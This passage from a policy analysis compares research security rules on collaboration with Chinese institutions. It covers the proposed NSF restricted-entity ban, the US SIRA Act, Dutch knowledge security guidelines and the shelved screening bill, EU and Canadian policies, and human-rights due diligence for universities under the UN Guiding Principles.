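The second binds a project's "senior/key personnel". According to the American law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, these are generally the people whom an approved proposal identifies or whose résumés it includes. During the award, they may not hold an appointment or position with a restricted entity or receive research support from one. They also may not collaborate with such an entity or its employees on research the NSF award funds.

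Suppose an American computer scientist applies for NSF funding to study why image-recognition software fails in fog. The scientist has a regular co-author at Beihang University in Beijing and holds an unpaid visiting post at the Harbin Institute of Technology. *General Research Security Requirements*, guidance from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State, lists both universities as restricted parties.

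Under NSF's plan, the scientist could not write up the fog project with the Beihang co-author. The two could still write a separate, privately funded paper on another subject, because the ban on collaborating covers only research that the NSF award funds. The plan would restrict affiliations more broadly. The scientist would have to give up the Harbin post even if it were unpaid and had nothing to do with fog or image recognition.

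The restricted entities are those on the lists in the letter's Appendix A. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* and RPI both count twelve lists there. The lists come from seven agencies, which Steptoe identifies as the Pentagon, the departments of Commerce, the Treasury, State and Homeland Security, the Federal Communications Commission, and Customs and Border Protection.

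RPI points out that the NSF prohibition depends on the lists and doesn't apply to an institution because of its country alone. NSF-funded researchers could still work with a Chinese university on none of the twelve lists, though it may be hard to find a leading engineering university that qualifies. News coverage made the ban sound broader. *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, relays a description of the ban as covering "nearly all Chinese research institutions".

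Once the policy takes effect, the university's authorised representative and the senior researchers will have to certify compliance when they submit a proposal. The university must also make sure its researchers know and follow the rule, and find and deal with any prohibited activity before spending NSF's money. NSF gave no exact starting date. It said it intended to start the policy when its new grant guidance or the corresponding purchasing policy took effect in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

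According to Steptoe, NSF's announcement did not define "research collaboration" or make clear whether the prohibition would apply to awards that were already running. Universities therefore have to guess whether the term includes a shared dataset or a visiting scholar. The reference to contracts might also cover buying standard research tools from a listed company, though Steptoe thinks this may fall outside the rule.

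RPI advises its researchers to assume that co-authorship, joint projects, subawards and sharing unpublished results count as collaboration. It expects publication questions to need case-by-case review. It tells researchers to consult the university before submitting a paper if a co-author belongs to a restricted entity or the acknowledgements mention support involving one.

Universities have a strong reason to read the term broadly, because a false certification can bring liability under the False Claims Act. Steptoe notes that "knowingly" in that Act includes recklessly. The firm recommends that universities move the preparation of NSF applications from individual professors to a central team that can screen every partner.

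NSF argues that sharing a common standard with the Pentagon will promote consistency and reduce administrative burden. The argument has some merit, because checking a name against a list is far easier than assessing a researcher's foreign ties. But a university would have to check twelve separate lists and recheck them as agencies change the names.

### What NSF dropped and what it kept

In November 2026 headlines reported that NSF had retreated on its grant rules. It had, but not on restricted entities.

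The confusion arose because NSF put several reforms into one document. In June it proposed to replace its main grant manual with a new Guidance on Financial Assistance. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (Federal Register, 2026), the first notice of the proposal, listed 30 November 2026 as the expiry date for approval of the existing collection of information from applicants. The draft followed a separate proposal from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to change grant-making across the government.

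The OMB proposal of 29 May is much broader. It would block collaboration with a wide range of countries on federally funded research, according to *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026). A country-based rule of this kind would apply even to a Chinese botany department that appears on no list. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that the proposal would also give political appointees approval power over grants and let agencies end active grants at any time based on agency priorities.

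The American Council on Education (ACE, 2026) and 60 other higher education associations opposed OMB's changes, and in August ACE asked NSF to pause any revisions that drew on them. NSF received more than 3,200 comments on its draft. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (2026) reports that NSF then removed the provisions that anticipated OMB's rule, including those that would have made grants easier to cancel and restricted payments for publication costs. NSF said it would consider related changes once OMB had issued its regulations. Congress had barred OMB from taking further action on the rule until 11 December 2026, so the country-based restrictions were on hold but could return.

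NSF's revised guidance, published for comment on 28 October, kept the ban on restricted entities. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB, a federation of 21 scientific societies, thanked NSF for tying the new prohibition to specific, named government lists. It also welcomed statutory definitions and a protection for taking part in international conferences and exchanges where scientific information is shared openly and reciprocally. An NSF-funded researcher could therefore probably still hear a Beihang professor speak at a conference and discuss the results with them, but the protection would probably not cover writing a joint paper under the NSF grant.

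Comments closed on 27 November. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) still described the restrictions as proposed on 4 December. Research organisations warned that the restrictions could complicate universities' compliance work and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. FASEB's comments were more favourable, and its first remaining recommendation concerned the termination of grants. The research community was therefore not united against restricting partners by list, although many organisations wanted a more precise rule.

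In early December 2026 the prohibition was formally still a proposal, and nobody had to certify compliance with it. But the University of South Alabama tells its researchers that NSF has already begun to apply the restrictions in some reviews of awards and proposals. This is only one university's account, and NSF could have reached similar results through its existing risk reviews. An applicant with a listed partner would still be unwise to rely on the prohibition being only a proposal.

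### From the SAFE Research Act to the SIRA Act

NSF can rewrite its own guidance, and a later director could rewrite it again. Some members of Congress want a statute that would bind every agency.

Lawmakers first tried to restrict collaborations through the SAFE Research Act, which the House included in its version of the fiscal 2026 defence act. According to the American Institute of Physics, the bill would have barred federal grants to researchers and institutions with broadly defined affiliations with "hostile foreign entities". Congress left it out of the final text in December 2025, so it did not become law.

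On 19 May 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, introduced a narrower bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or SIRA Act. It would control what people and institutions do with federal money, whereas the SAFE Research Act would have disqualified them because of their affiliations. The SIRA Act would forbid anyone who receives, or works under, a federal research award to use the funds for research collaboration with an entity on a restricted list, or with "an individual associated with such an entity". A Senate companion bill contains nearly the same prohibition.

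The bill supplies the definition of research collaboration that Steptoe found missing from NSF's letter, but the definition is very broad. Research collaboration would mean "any activity conducted as part of a federally funded research award", including co-authorship, sharing data or software, joint laboratories, visiting appointments and joint supervision of students. Agency heads could add any other arrangement. The bill would prohibit co-authoring scholarly papers and has no exemption for open publication.

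The SIRA Act's phrase "associated with" may prove as troublesome as the definition. NSF's letter refers to a restricted entity's employees, whom a university can usually identify. Suppose the scientist studying fog hires a doctoral student who graduated from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, another institution on RPI's list. The student now works only for the American university, so NSF's prohibition would not apply. But if the student still writes papers with a former supervisor in China, a cautious university lawyer might wonder whether the student remains "associated" with the Chinese university under the SIRA Act. The bill leaves such questions to guidance from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

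It also covers more lists than NSF's letter. It names 14, including the Entity List, the Section 1260H and 1286 lists and the forced-labour list. It also covers any other list that the president or certain cabinet members designate as restricting dealings for national security, foreign policy or human rights reasons, so the administration could expand the ban without new legislation.

An agency head could waive the prohibition case by case if the waiver is necessary to advance US national security interests, or if the agency head finds that a specific goal in science, public health or national security "cannot reasonably be achieved" without the collaboration. Within 30 days the agency would have to tell Congress in writing who received the waiver, why, and what mitigation measures applied, if any.

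The second ground is hard to meet but usable. If a listed Chinese university held the only samples of a new influenza strain, an American virologist could name the purpose and show that no other partner would serve it. A team that merely expected to work faster with its listed partner would have a weak case, even if that partner were the best laboratory in the field. Agency heads would also have a reason to refuse doubtful cases, because each approval would go to Congress with the recipient's name.

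Under the older reviews, a researcher could offer mitigation to keep a project. The SIRA Act would allow mitigation only after the researcher had persuaded the head of an agency that the work was essential or served national security.

Supporters also tried to get the same kind of restricted-list provision enacted more quickly by adding it to the annual defence act. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted their amendment, drafted on 16 June 2026, among proposed changes to that act. Neither the bill nor the amendment binds a university unless Congress enacts it.

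## Where do the Netherlands, the European Union and Canada draw the line?

The Netherlands advises its universities on Chinese partners but leaves the choice to them. Its government has wanted to screen people who work on sensitive technology since 2022, but dropped its draft plan for doing so in June 2026. The European Union recommends case-by-case assessment to its members, yet closes part of its own research programme to Chinese organisations. Under a fixed rule, Canada's federal funders refuse a grant only if the research advances a listed technology and someone on the project has ties to a listed institution.

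### Dutch knowledge security

The Dutch call research security "knowledge security", a term that also covers covert influence on universities and unethical use of research abroad. Ministries, universities, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) and the research funder NWO issued national guidelines on it in January 2022 and revised them in 2026.

The revised Dutch guidelines make an institution's leaders responsible for its collaborations and call for a "country-neutral and non-discriminatory" approach, according to *Academic freedom may have to give way to knowledge security*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine, Cursor. A Dutch university may turn down a Chinese laboratory for designing missiles, but it shouldn't suspect every applicant from China. The guidelines note that staff don't always find this distinction easy. They also recognise for the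 first time that security measures can harm the openness they are supposed to protect, but they omit a 2022 warning that measures should not "go too far".

Universities assess proposed collaborations against a common set of risk indicators that the ministry and the institutions drew up. *Indicatoren voor Risico-inschatting Internationale Samenwerkingen Kennisveiligheid* (2025) groups them under four headings: the legal framework, the partner's affiliations and type of organisation, the field and type of research, and dependence and influence.

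If a university is unsure, it can ask the National Contact Point for Knowledge Security, where several ministries and the intelligence services agree on a single, non-binding answer. The Contact Point has given more than 640 pieces of advice in four years, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter to parliament of 11 June.

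The research firm Dialogic evaluated the Contact Point for the ministry. Its *Evaluation Knowledge Security Desk* (2026) credits the Contact Point with raising awareness and helping institutions develop their policies, but finds that more experienced institutions now consider its advice rather generic. The education minister, Rianne Letschert, responded with plans for a centre of expertise on sanctions, export law and sensitive technology. The Contact Point will also start warning institutions about risks without waiting to be asked.

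The advice may be generic partly because universities can't tell the Contact Point whom they are asking about. Its website tells them not to send names, CVs or publications, and they also may not send details that would identify someone indirectly. *Knowledge Security Desk set to use personal data*, an article in VU Amsterdam's magazine Ad Valvas, points out that this is awkward in a small academic world, where a professor's subject and job title may be enough to identify them. There are signs that the Contact Point has sometimes processed personal data anyway.

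A bill would give the Contact Point's advisory work a legal basis and let it process personal data, including information about researchers whom prosecutors have charged with espionage or theft of trade secrets. A university could then get advice about a particular Chinese professor. The bill is temporary because the Contact Point is a temporary body. It has been through public consultation, and in June 2026 Letschert aimed to send it to parliament before the end of the year.

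Non-binding advice can still stop a project. According to an investigation by the broadcaster NOS that the ministry cites, hundreds of collaborations and job applications have failed because of advice from Dutch universities' own knowledge security teams. Dialogic's *Knowledge security* (2026), a survey of the sector, found that many institutions have moved from writing knowledge security policies to carrying them out.

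The binding rules are narrower. No Dutch law gives universities the task of guarding national security, as a member of parliament and the then minister agreed in a written exchange (Heite and Bruins, 2025, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). Universities must obey export controls and sanctions, and a government task force helps them comply with the sanctions on transferring certain knowledge, which cover North Korea, Iran, Belarus and Russia but not China. Since May 2025 it has also been a crime to leak sensitive information that is not a state secret, or to act on a foreign government's instructions, if this could seriously harm Dutch interests. The minister can use existing powers to intervene when a university wants a collaboration that the cabinet considers a risk to national security.

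### The screening bill

The guidelines mostly help universities judge organisations and projects. Successive ministers also wanted the state to check individuals, because a researcher who joins a Dutch laboratory can learn things that the laboratory would not share under any contract with a foreign university.

Robbert Dijkgraaf, then education minister, announced the screening in 2022. The first plan covered only people from outside the EU and treated entire subject areas as sensitive. KNAW and others wanted a more precise plan, according to Ad Valvas' *Screening of foreign students and researchers still years away*. Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, set out to narrow the subjects. He also extended the screening to people from the EU, because the government's lawyer had advised him not to distinguish between Europeans and non-Europeans, as Erasmus Magazine's *Knowledge safety* reports.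 Dutch courts had already ruled that excluding Iranian researchers from projects that might involve missile technology was discrimination.

The bill that Bruins published for consultation in April 2025 therefore based screening on the technology involved. The Dutch government's *Screening for researchers wishing to handle sensitive knowledge* names AI, nuclear technology, quantum technology, biotechnology and microchips among the areas with the greatest risk. Each institution would have had to identify which of its laboratories or projects used sensitive knowledge. Any new researcher or master's student who wanted to work in them would then have needed screening, whatever their background.

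The bill would have required screening for both a Dutch graduate from Groningen and a Chinese graduate from Beihang University, which has close ties to China's defence industry, if they joined a laboratory in Delft that develops generative AI. It would not have required screening for a historian from Beihang who joined an archive in Leiden.

Justis, the screening agency of the Ministry of Justice and Security, was to do the vetting. According to DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands to screen academics to stop knowledge leaks*, it would have looked at a person's police record, education, jobs, family background and contacts with certain regimes. It could also have used information from the intelligence services. Both recruits would have faced the same procedure, but not necessarily the same level of suspicion. Bruins told parliament that Justis could take account of the security services' threat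 assessment, which includes China, Russia and Iran.

Bruins defended the broad coverage on both legal and security grounds. Foreign intelligence services are known to pressure academics from countries other than their own, so a check limited to Chinese passport holders would miss a Dutch or Italian researcher whom Chinese officials had recruited. He accepted that someone who passed the check could be recruited later.

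### What the universities objected to

The Dutch government expected about 8,000 screenings a year, while Universities of the Netherlands (UNL) expected around 20,000, most of them between May and September, just before the academic year begins. DutchNews.nl's *Universities warn student screening will hurt their reputation* (2025) reports that the government considered 115 research fields high-risk, including generative AI, genetic modification and hydrogen studies.

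The two estimates could differ so much because the number of people to be screened depended on how each university applied the bill. A computer science department might count only the group that trains large models, or every group whose students can use the same server. A cautious university would choose the second, and thousands more people would need screening.

The universities worried most about delay, since a good doctoral candidate with offers from Eindhoven and Munich might not wait months for Justis to complete the screening. Bruins replied that other countries were moving in the same direction. In May 2025, when a member of parliament asked which countries besides France and the United Kingdom required such screening, he gave Australia and Japan as examples. That answers only part of the objection, because Dutch universities could still lose candidates to British ones if screening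 takes three months in the Netherlands and three weeks in the United Kingdom.

The second dispute was about money. Screening would have been free, but the bill also required universities to separate sensitive technology from their other work. For Eindhoven this could have meant secure rooms with their own IT systems, as its head of knowledge security explained in Cursor's *Netherlands at risk of becoming administrative country*. The ministry estimated the universities' costs at about €8.1 million a year plus €32 million at the start.

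Bruins first told parliament that he had no extra money. In his written answers he compared knowledge security to fire safety and data protection, which universities also pay for out of their general budgets. The comparison has limits, since neglecting fire safety mainly endangers a university's own staff and students, while this bill was mainly meant to protect the country. Bruins acknowledged that purpose but argued that national security was in the universities' interest too. By June 2025 the government had pledged €15 million.

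### Why the minister dropped the broad version

Letschert told parliament on 11 June 2026 that the broad screening was not feasible. In the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), she judged it on effectiveness, practicability and proportionality, and largely accepted the universities' case on the first two. The bill lacked a precise enough way to decide where screening was necessary, so there might be far more checks than planned, and the resulting queues would drive talent away. She said proportionality could be assessed only once those problems had been solved.

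Her letter also describes problems that had received less attention. Government lawyers found that universities would have to publish their decisions about which units were sensitive, which would have given foreign intelligence services an official guide to the laboratories most worth targeting. Letschert wanted the government to choose the units instead, but this requires people who understand both the latest science and the threat to national security, and the government couldn't secure enough of this scarce expertise.

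Justis said it could do the screening if the government limited and phased the start, provided secure buildings and IT in time, and paid enough. The education inspectorate, which was supposed to supervise the system, couldn't tell whether supervision would be possible. Among other things, it asked what the bill meant by "access". The number of screenings depends on the answers to questions such as whether a doctoral student who can open a shared folder but never does has access to the technology in it.

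The bill would also have left out companies. In a joint project between a university and a chip maker, it would have required screening for the university's staff but not the company's, even if they all used the same designs.

The new governing coalition had agreed to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU. This would have considerably reduced the number of people screened, but Letschert told parliament that it would not be legally defensible. The Netherlands therefore has to limit screening by subject or type of job rather than by nationality.

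On 30 October, in the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), she reported on a feasibility study of a narrower version. It would have a shorter list of sensitive technologies, though she could not yet say which fields would remain, and she was considering leaving out master's students. *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), in Radboud University's magazine *Vox*, reports that she was also studying an alternative in which institutions would have to run their own access policies, without state screening.

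KNAW and NWO welcomed the narrower plan but still saw risks to academic freedom and a danger of unintended discrimination. UNL said universities would prefer to take responsibility themselves and asked for clearer rules on dual-use research such as drone technology.

Letschert hopes to report on feasibility in spring 2027. Justis had said that screening could not start before 2028, and Bruins later aimed for mid-2027. Even 2028 now looks early, because the government must still redraft the bill, consult the Council of State and get it through parliament. Until screening starts, the universities do their own checks, with help from the €80 million that Letschert has set aside up to 2031 for digital and physical protection.

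### The EU's recommendation and its own money

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, adopted a recommendation on research security on 23 May 2024. It has no legal force, so its influence depends on whether governments, funders and universities choose to follow it. Bruins noted that it also came with no funding.

The EU recommendation covers three dangers: the transfer of critical knowledge that could affect Europe's security, foreign interference in research, and the use of research to undermine EU values and fundamental rights. It asks funders and universities to assess risks before a project starts, and it asks governments to set up support services for universities. The Dutch Contact Point is one model for such a service.

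The approach is country-neutral and risk-based. Country-neutral means that a university asks every foreign partner the same questions, even partners in friendly countries. The country still matters, because the university judges the risk from the combination of its own strengths and weaknesses, the research field, the partner's country and the partner organisation. For a project on AI and traffic forecasting, a laboratory in Chile and one at Beihang would get the same questions, but Beihang's military ties would lead to a very different answer. AI is also a sensitive research field, and in October 2023 the European Commission had already named it as one of four technologies with the most sensitive and immediate risks.

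A risk-based system allows for mitigation. A university might work with the Beihang laboratory on published traffic data but deny it access to unpublished software. The disadvantage is that two universities can reach opposite conclusions about the same partner, and a partner refused by one can try another.

The EU is less neutral towards China when it funds research itself. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, does not normally fund Chinese organisations, though they can join some projects at their own expense. Horizon Europe's work programme for 2023–2024 also barred organisations established in China from all "innovation actions", whether as partners, subcontractors or unpaid contributors.

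An innovation action develops or tests something close to practical use, such as a prototype, while a research and innovation action seeks new knowledge or explores whether an idea could work. If a European consortium piloted an AI system that helps bus drivers see in fog, the ban would exclude every Chinese university, including one with no military ties. The general ban would not apply to a study of why image recognition fails in fog.

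The European Commission can close individual Horizon Europe topics to Chinese organisations. The programme's regulation lets it restrict participation to protect the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security, for example by admitting only organisations from member states and selected other countries. The Commission can also change the general conditions with each work programme. AI applicants therefore have to check the conditions of each call, because a Chinese partner from an earlier project may no longer be eligible.

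More European rules may follow. The Dutch ministry says it supports a European centre of expertise, a shared platform for checking partners, and research security measures in the planned European Research Area Act and in the programme that will succeed Horizon Europe in 2028. The act could make parts of the recommendation legally binding.

### Canada's two conditions

Canada announced its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern in January 2024 and has applied it since 1 May of that year. It covers grants from the three federal research councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment and buildings.

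The policy relies on two lists. One contains sensitive technology research areas in 11 broad categories, including AI and big data. The other contains more than 100 universities, institutes and laboratories with links to foreign armed forces or security services, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. The funders refuse an application if the research would advance a listed technology and any researcher involved in the funded work is currently affiliated with a listed institution or receives money or in-kind support from one.

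Canadian funders refuse a grant under these rules only if the research involves a listed technology and the researcher is affiliated with a listed institution. Suppose the computer scientist who studies image recognition in fog worked in Toronto and still held an unpaid visiting post at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Canadian list. The funders would refuse the grant because computer vision is a listed technology. They could still fund a Toronto botanist with the same post to study mosses, or a second computer scientist to study image recognition in fog while holding a visiting post at an unlisted Chinese university.

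The word "advance" narrows the rule further. Using existing image-recognition software to count birds does not advance computer vision. The case is less clear when a team improves the recognition method while adapting the software to its birds.

Researchers named in an application that would advance a listed technology must attest that they have no such ties. They can give up a post or funding arrangement before applying, because the policy covers only current affiliations. Having studied in Harbin ten years ago therefore doesn't disqualify a scientist, and researchers with current ties have a clear way to become eligible. But those who resign keep their knowledge and friendships, so the policy may miss some of the risk that worried Dutch ministers.

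Canada's rule is easier to run than the Dutch bill would have been. The funders check for affiliations with listed institutions, which applicants can declare on a form, and don't need to investigate anyone's family. The rule applies regardless of citizenship, so it covers a Canadian with a post at a listed university in Harbin but not a Chinese citizen with no such affiliation. However, it depends on the list being complete. A partner that does military work but isn't listed passes this test, although other checks may still stop the project.

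The rule is also narrower than the American ones. The ban that the US National Science Foundation proposed in July 2026 would stop researchers in any field, whether botany or computer science, from using a grant to work with a listed university.

### What triggers each rule

The table shows what sets off each country's main checks, as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Status |
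|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch guidelines and Contact Point | A combination of partner, subject, person and dependence on foreign money | The university decides, with non-binding advice if it asks | In use, revised in 2026 |
| Dutch screening bill of April 2025 | Subject first, then any person who wants access | Justis would screen the person | Dropped in June 2026; a narrower version is under study |
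| EU Council Recommendation | A combination of subject, partner, country and the university's own situation | The university or funder assesses and reduces the risk | Non-binding since May 2024 |
| Horizon Europe | Partner's country combined with type of project | Chinese organisations cannot join innovation actions | In the 2023–2024 work programme; later calls set their own conditions |
| Canadian policy on sensitive research | Subject combined with a researcher's listed affiliation or funder | Federal funders refuse the grant | In force since May 2024 |
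| United Kingdom | Subject, person, partner or ultimate funder, depending on the law | A licence, a certificate, loss of a grant or prosecution | In force |
| United States | A listed partner combined with federal research money | No funding for the joint work | In force for Pentagon grants; proposed for the National Science Foundation |

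## Do the rules require universities to consider human rights?

British, Dutch and EU guidance advises universities to consider human rights before working with a Chinese partner, but very little of it requires them to reject one. American rules come closer to requiring this, because US officials have put some Chinese companies and police bodies on restricted-party lists over abuses in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. The United Nations wrote the most detailed standard for judging a partner on human rights, but it wrote it for companies.

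### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN first considered a much stronger draft, known as the Norms, which would have given companies the same range of human rights duties that states accept by treaty. Business groups and human rights campaigners fought over it, few governments supported it, and the UN's human rights commission declined to act. The UN then gave the job to the political scientist John Ruggie. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) sets out what existing standards imply for states and companies without creating new obligations in international law. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by others, including companies. Companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy.

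A company that respects human rights adopts a public policy, carries out due diligence and helps remedy any harm it has caused or contributed to. The United Nations edition of the Principles divides due diligence into four steps: assessing actual and possible harm, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works, and telling outsiders what the company has done.

The Canadian linguists who wanted to build a speech recogniser for a minority language of western China could follow the same steps. They would first identify who might suffer, in this case speakers whose phone calls the police intercept. They should do this before signing a contract, because its terms can raise or lower the risk. The Principles also call for consulting the people affected. The linguists could hardly ask villagers in the region about the police, so they would consult the substitutes the Principles allow,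 such as independent experts and human rights defenders. They might then refuse the police supplier's money and withhold the trained model from the supplier. Later they would check whether the supplier had obtained the model anyway, and publish an account that did not put the speakers in more danger.

The university might reject the same project because a newspaper could find out about it. That would protect its reputation, but it wouldn't be human-rights due diligence, which must also cover risks to the people affected. The amount of investigation needed depends mainly on how severe the harm could be, judged by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Even a three-person laboratory may therefore need to investigate a partner thoroughly.

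The linguists also couldn't excuse the harm by pointing to the recogniser's benefits for deaf speakers of the language. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011), the UN human rights office's guide to the Principles, states that benefits in one area don't offset harm to human rights in another.

### Who is responsible for a face-recognition paper?

Under the Principles, an organisation's responsibility depends on whether it causes harm, contributes to it or is only linked to it through a partner. The UN guide gives examples of each. A factory owner who exposes workers to hazards without safety equipment causes harm. An internet company contributes to harm if it gives a government data about its users and the government uses the data to prosecute dissidents. A manufacturer of medical scanners may be only linked to harm if clinics use the scanners to identify female foetuses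 for abortion.

Suppose a British university and a Chinese laboratory publish a method for recognising faces partly covered by scarves. The laboratory later builds the method into a camera system for the Xinjiang police, who use it to find and detain people for praying.

The police, not the British university, caused the detentions. The university could still have caused a separate harm if its own staff had collected photographs for the study without people's consent.

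Whether the university contributed to the detentions depends on what its staff did besides writing the paper. The case would be strong if they had tuned the software on police footage, trained the engineers who installed it or added a function that sorts faces by ethnicity. If they had only published a general method, the university's position would be closer to the scanner manufacturer's. It would then most likely be linked to the harm, because its partner built their joint method into the police system.

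The link becomes doubtful if a company with no connection to either author reads the paper and builds the same system. The detained people would be no better off, but the university would have no relationship with the company through which to influence it.

These distinctions determine what the university should do next. If it contributed to the harm, it should stop contributing, help provide a remedy, and use its "leverage", the Principles' term for the ability to change a partner's conduct, to reduce the remaining harm. If it is only linked to the harm, it doesn't owe the victims a remedy, but it should still press its partner to change. A university that has no leverage and can't gain any should consider ending the relationship, after checking whether leaving would hurt people.

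A university has the most leverage before a project starts, when the partner still wants its data, staff and name. It can then insist on a contract that keeps unpublished code from the police. Once the paper is published, anyone can use the method, and leaving the partnership only withholds future help. So for open research, most of the protection has to come from the first assessment.

### Do the Principles bind universities?

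The Principles are not law. Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017), a discussion paper, describes them as non-binding and not designed to create legal liability. According to the UN guide, however, respecting human rights is not optional, because it is a standard expected of every business, whatever the local law requires. A company that ignores this standard may lose investors, permits or staff even if no court can punish it.

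Courts can punish complicity in a crime, but it is much harder to establish. In international criminal law, the usual test is whether someone knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on the crime. Writing a general paper on covered faces would seldom meet that test, but adjusting the cameras at a detention camp might.

The Principles apply to every business enterprise regardless of size, sector, ownership or structure. Universities could also object that they aren't businesses, but Precht (2017), in *Unmet Duty of Western Universities in China to Uphold Human Rights*, argues that this scope is broad enough to include them. Of the 27 Western institutions Precht counted with branch campuses in mainland China, none made a human rights commitment on the websites describing those campuses, and none had formally reported on its human rights impact in China.

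In *Universities’ responsibilities to respect and protect human rights transnationally*, Genoud and Pils (2023) reach the same conclusion by examining British universities' ties with China. They argue that universities should follow the Principles if they are businesses, and have even stronger reasons to do so if they are not. They are mainly concerned with academic freedom, which Chinese officials threatened at Sheffield Hallam, rather than surveillance technology. They also think that universities can't protect academic freedom properly while they depend so heavily on commercial income.

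The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires commercial organisations with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement about slavery in their operations and supply chains. This includes many universities, since having educational aims does not exempt an organisation. However, an organisation can comply by stating that it has taken no steps to address slavery.

Governments can act without settling whether a university is a business. Ruggie argues that the more an enterprise relies on taxpayers, the stronger the state's reason to make sure it respects human rights, if necessary by requiring due diligence. UKRI could add human-rights due diligence to its grant terms, as it added research security checks in 2021.

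### A duty to ask and a duty to stop

British guidance has long mentioned repression. An older edition of *Trusted Research Guidance for Academia*, from CPNI (the security agency now called NPSA), warns that a hostile state may use its technological and military advantages "against its own people" to keep its regime stable. The warning is part of a description of the states that British academics should worry about, alongside those states' pursuit of economic and military advantage. It gives universities a reason for caution but doesn't specify when they should refuse a collaboration.

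The agency also teaches the subject through NPSA's *Implementation Scenario Videos*, which use real events from British universities. The first is called "Authoritarian government", but the series is meant to help academics identify and reduce research security risks.

Some universities ask about human rights directly. York St John University's *Research security* page tells researchers to consider whether their work could violate human rights, as well as whether it has commercial value or military applications. It suggests searching for the partner's name together with words such as "controversy" and "military". The page does not tell researchers to stop if they find that their work could violate human rights.

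Dutch and EU policy gives human rights a more secure place than UK policy does. In Dutch policy, knowledge security covers unethical use of research abroad, and the EU's 2024 recommendation covers threats to fundamental rights. UKRI's definition of Trusted Research, which York St John quotes, is about protecting "the UK's intellectual property, sensitive research, people and infrastructure". That definition doesn't cover harm to a Uyghur shopkeeper in Kashgar, for example. A British reviewer may still raise such harm as a question of ethics, while a Dutch reviewer can treat it as a knowledge security problem. In both countries, the university normally decides what to do about it.

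Export law requires officials to stop some exports on human-rights grounds. British officials must refuse a licence if they find a clear risk that the items might be used for internal repression. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, exporters must notify the authorities if their own due diligence shows that certain surveillance items are intended for repression or serious human rights violations, even if no control list covers them. The authorities then decide whether the export needs a licence.

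These provisions affect little academic work. The EU rule covers items specially designed for covert surveillance, and export controls largely exempt published research. The paper on covered faces could go to Xinjiang without a licence, but the researchers might well need one to send unpublished software that they had adapted for police cameras.

### Listings over Xinjiang

The United States has no general rule requiring researchers to consider human rights in China. Instead, it addresses human rights through its lists of restricted organisations. In the best-known case, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in October 2019 over the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Twenty were police or other government bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera manufacturer Hikvision, the face-recognition company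 SenseTime and the speech-technology company iFlytek.

The department's formal reason was that these organisations had acted against US foreign policy interests. In 2023 it wrote into its rules that those interests include protecting human rights, but a listing over human rights remains a tool of foreign policy. In 2020 it listed the Chinese police's Institute of Forensic Science over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023, when the US government wanted China's help against fentanyl trafficking. A university relying on the list would have seen the institute's status improve, although no official had found that the abuses had stopped.

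The forced-labour list is also based on human-rights concerns, but neither it nor the Entity List stops a listed company's chemists from co-writing an openly published paper with American colleagues.

The SIRA Act would change this for federally funded work. An American chemist could no longer use a federal grant to study battery materials with a company listed over forced labour, even if the materials had no use in surveillance. But the bill would let an agency head waive the ban without considering whether the project might harm Uyghurs.

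Campaigners think the present system misses most of the help that Chinese surveillance companies receive. The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) includes research partnerships and talent recruitment in that help, and argues that export controls have failed to deal with cloud computing and intangible transfers of technology. The claim about intangible transfers is too sweeping, because emailing controlled software abroad can require a licence, but it is fairer for open research, which is deliberately exempt from the controls.

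### MIT and the genetics journals

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had partnerships with two of the companies listed in October 2019. It announced an AI research alliance with SenseTime in February 2018, and its computer science laboratory signed a five-year agreement with iFlytek that June. Human Rights Watch had reported in October 2017 that iFlytek supplied voice-recognition systems to police in Xinjiang, so anyone assessing the company under the UN Principles before MIT signed could have found that report.

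In April 2019 MIT introduced an extra review for projects connected with China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Reviewers were to consider political, civil and human rights as well as national security, which made MIT's policy broader than any US funding rule of the time. After the October listings MIT said it would review its relationships with the companies, and in February 2020 it ended its relationship with iFlytek. Because that decision followed both MIT's new review process and the government's listings, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

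In genetics, journals stopped some work that universities and funders had allowed. Yves Moreau, an engineer at the Belgian university KU Leuven, spent years writing to journal editors about studies that used DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. He doubted that people in a region under heavy police control could freely refuse to give a sample, and some of the studies' authors worked for the police.

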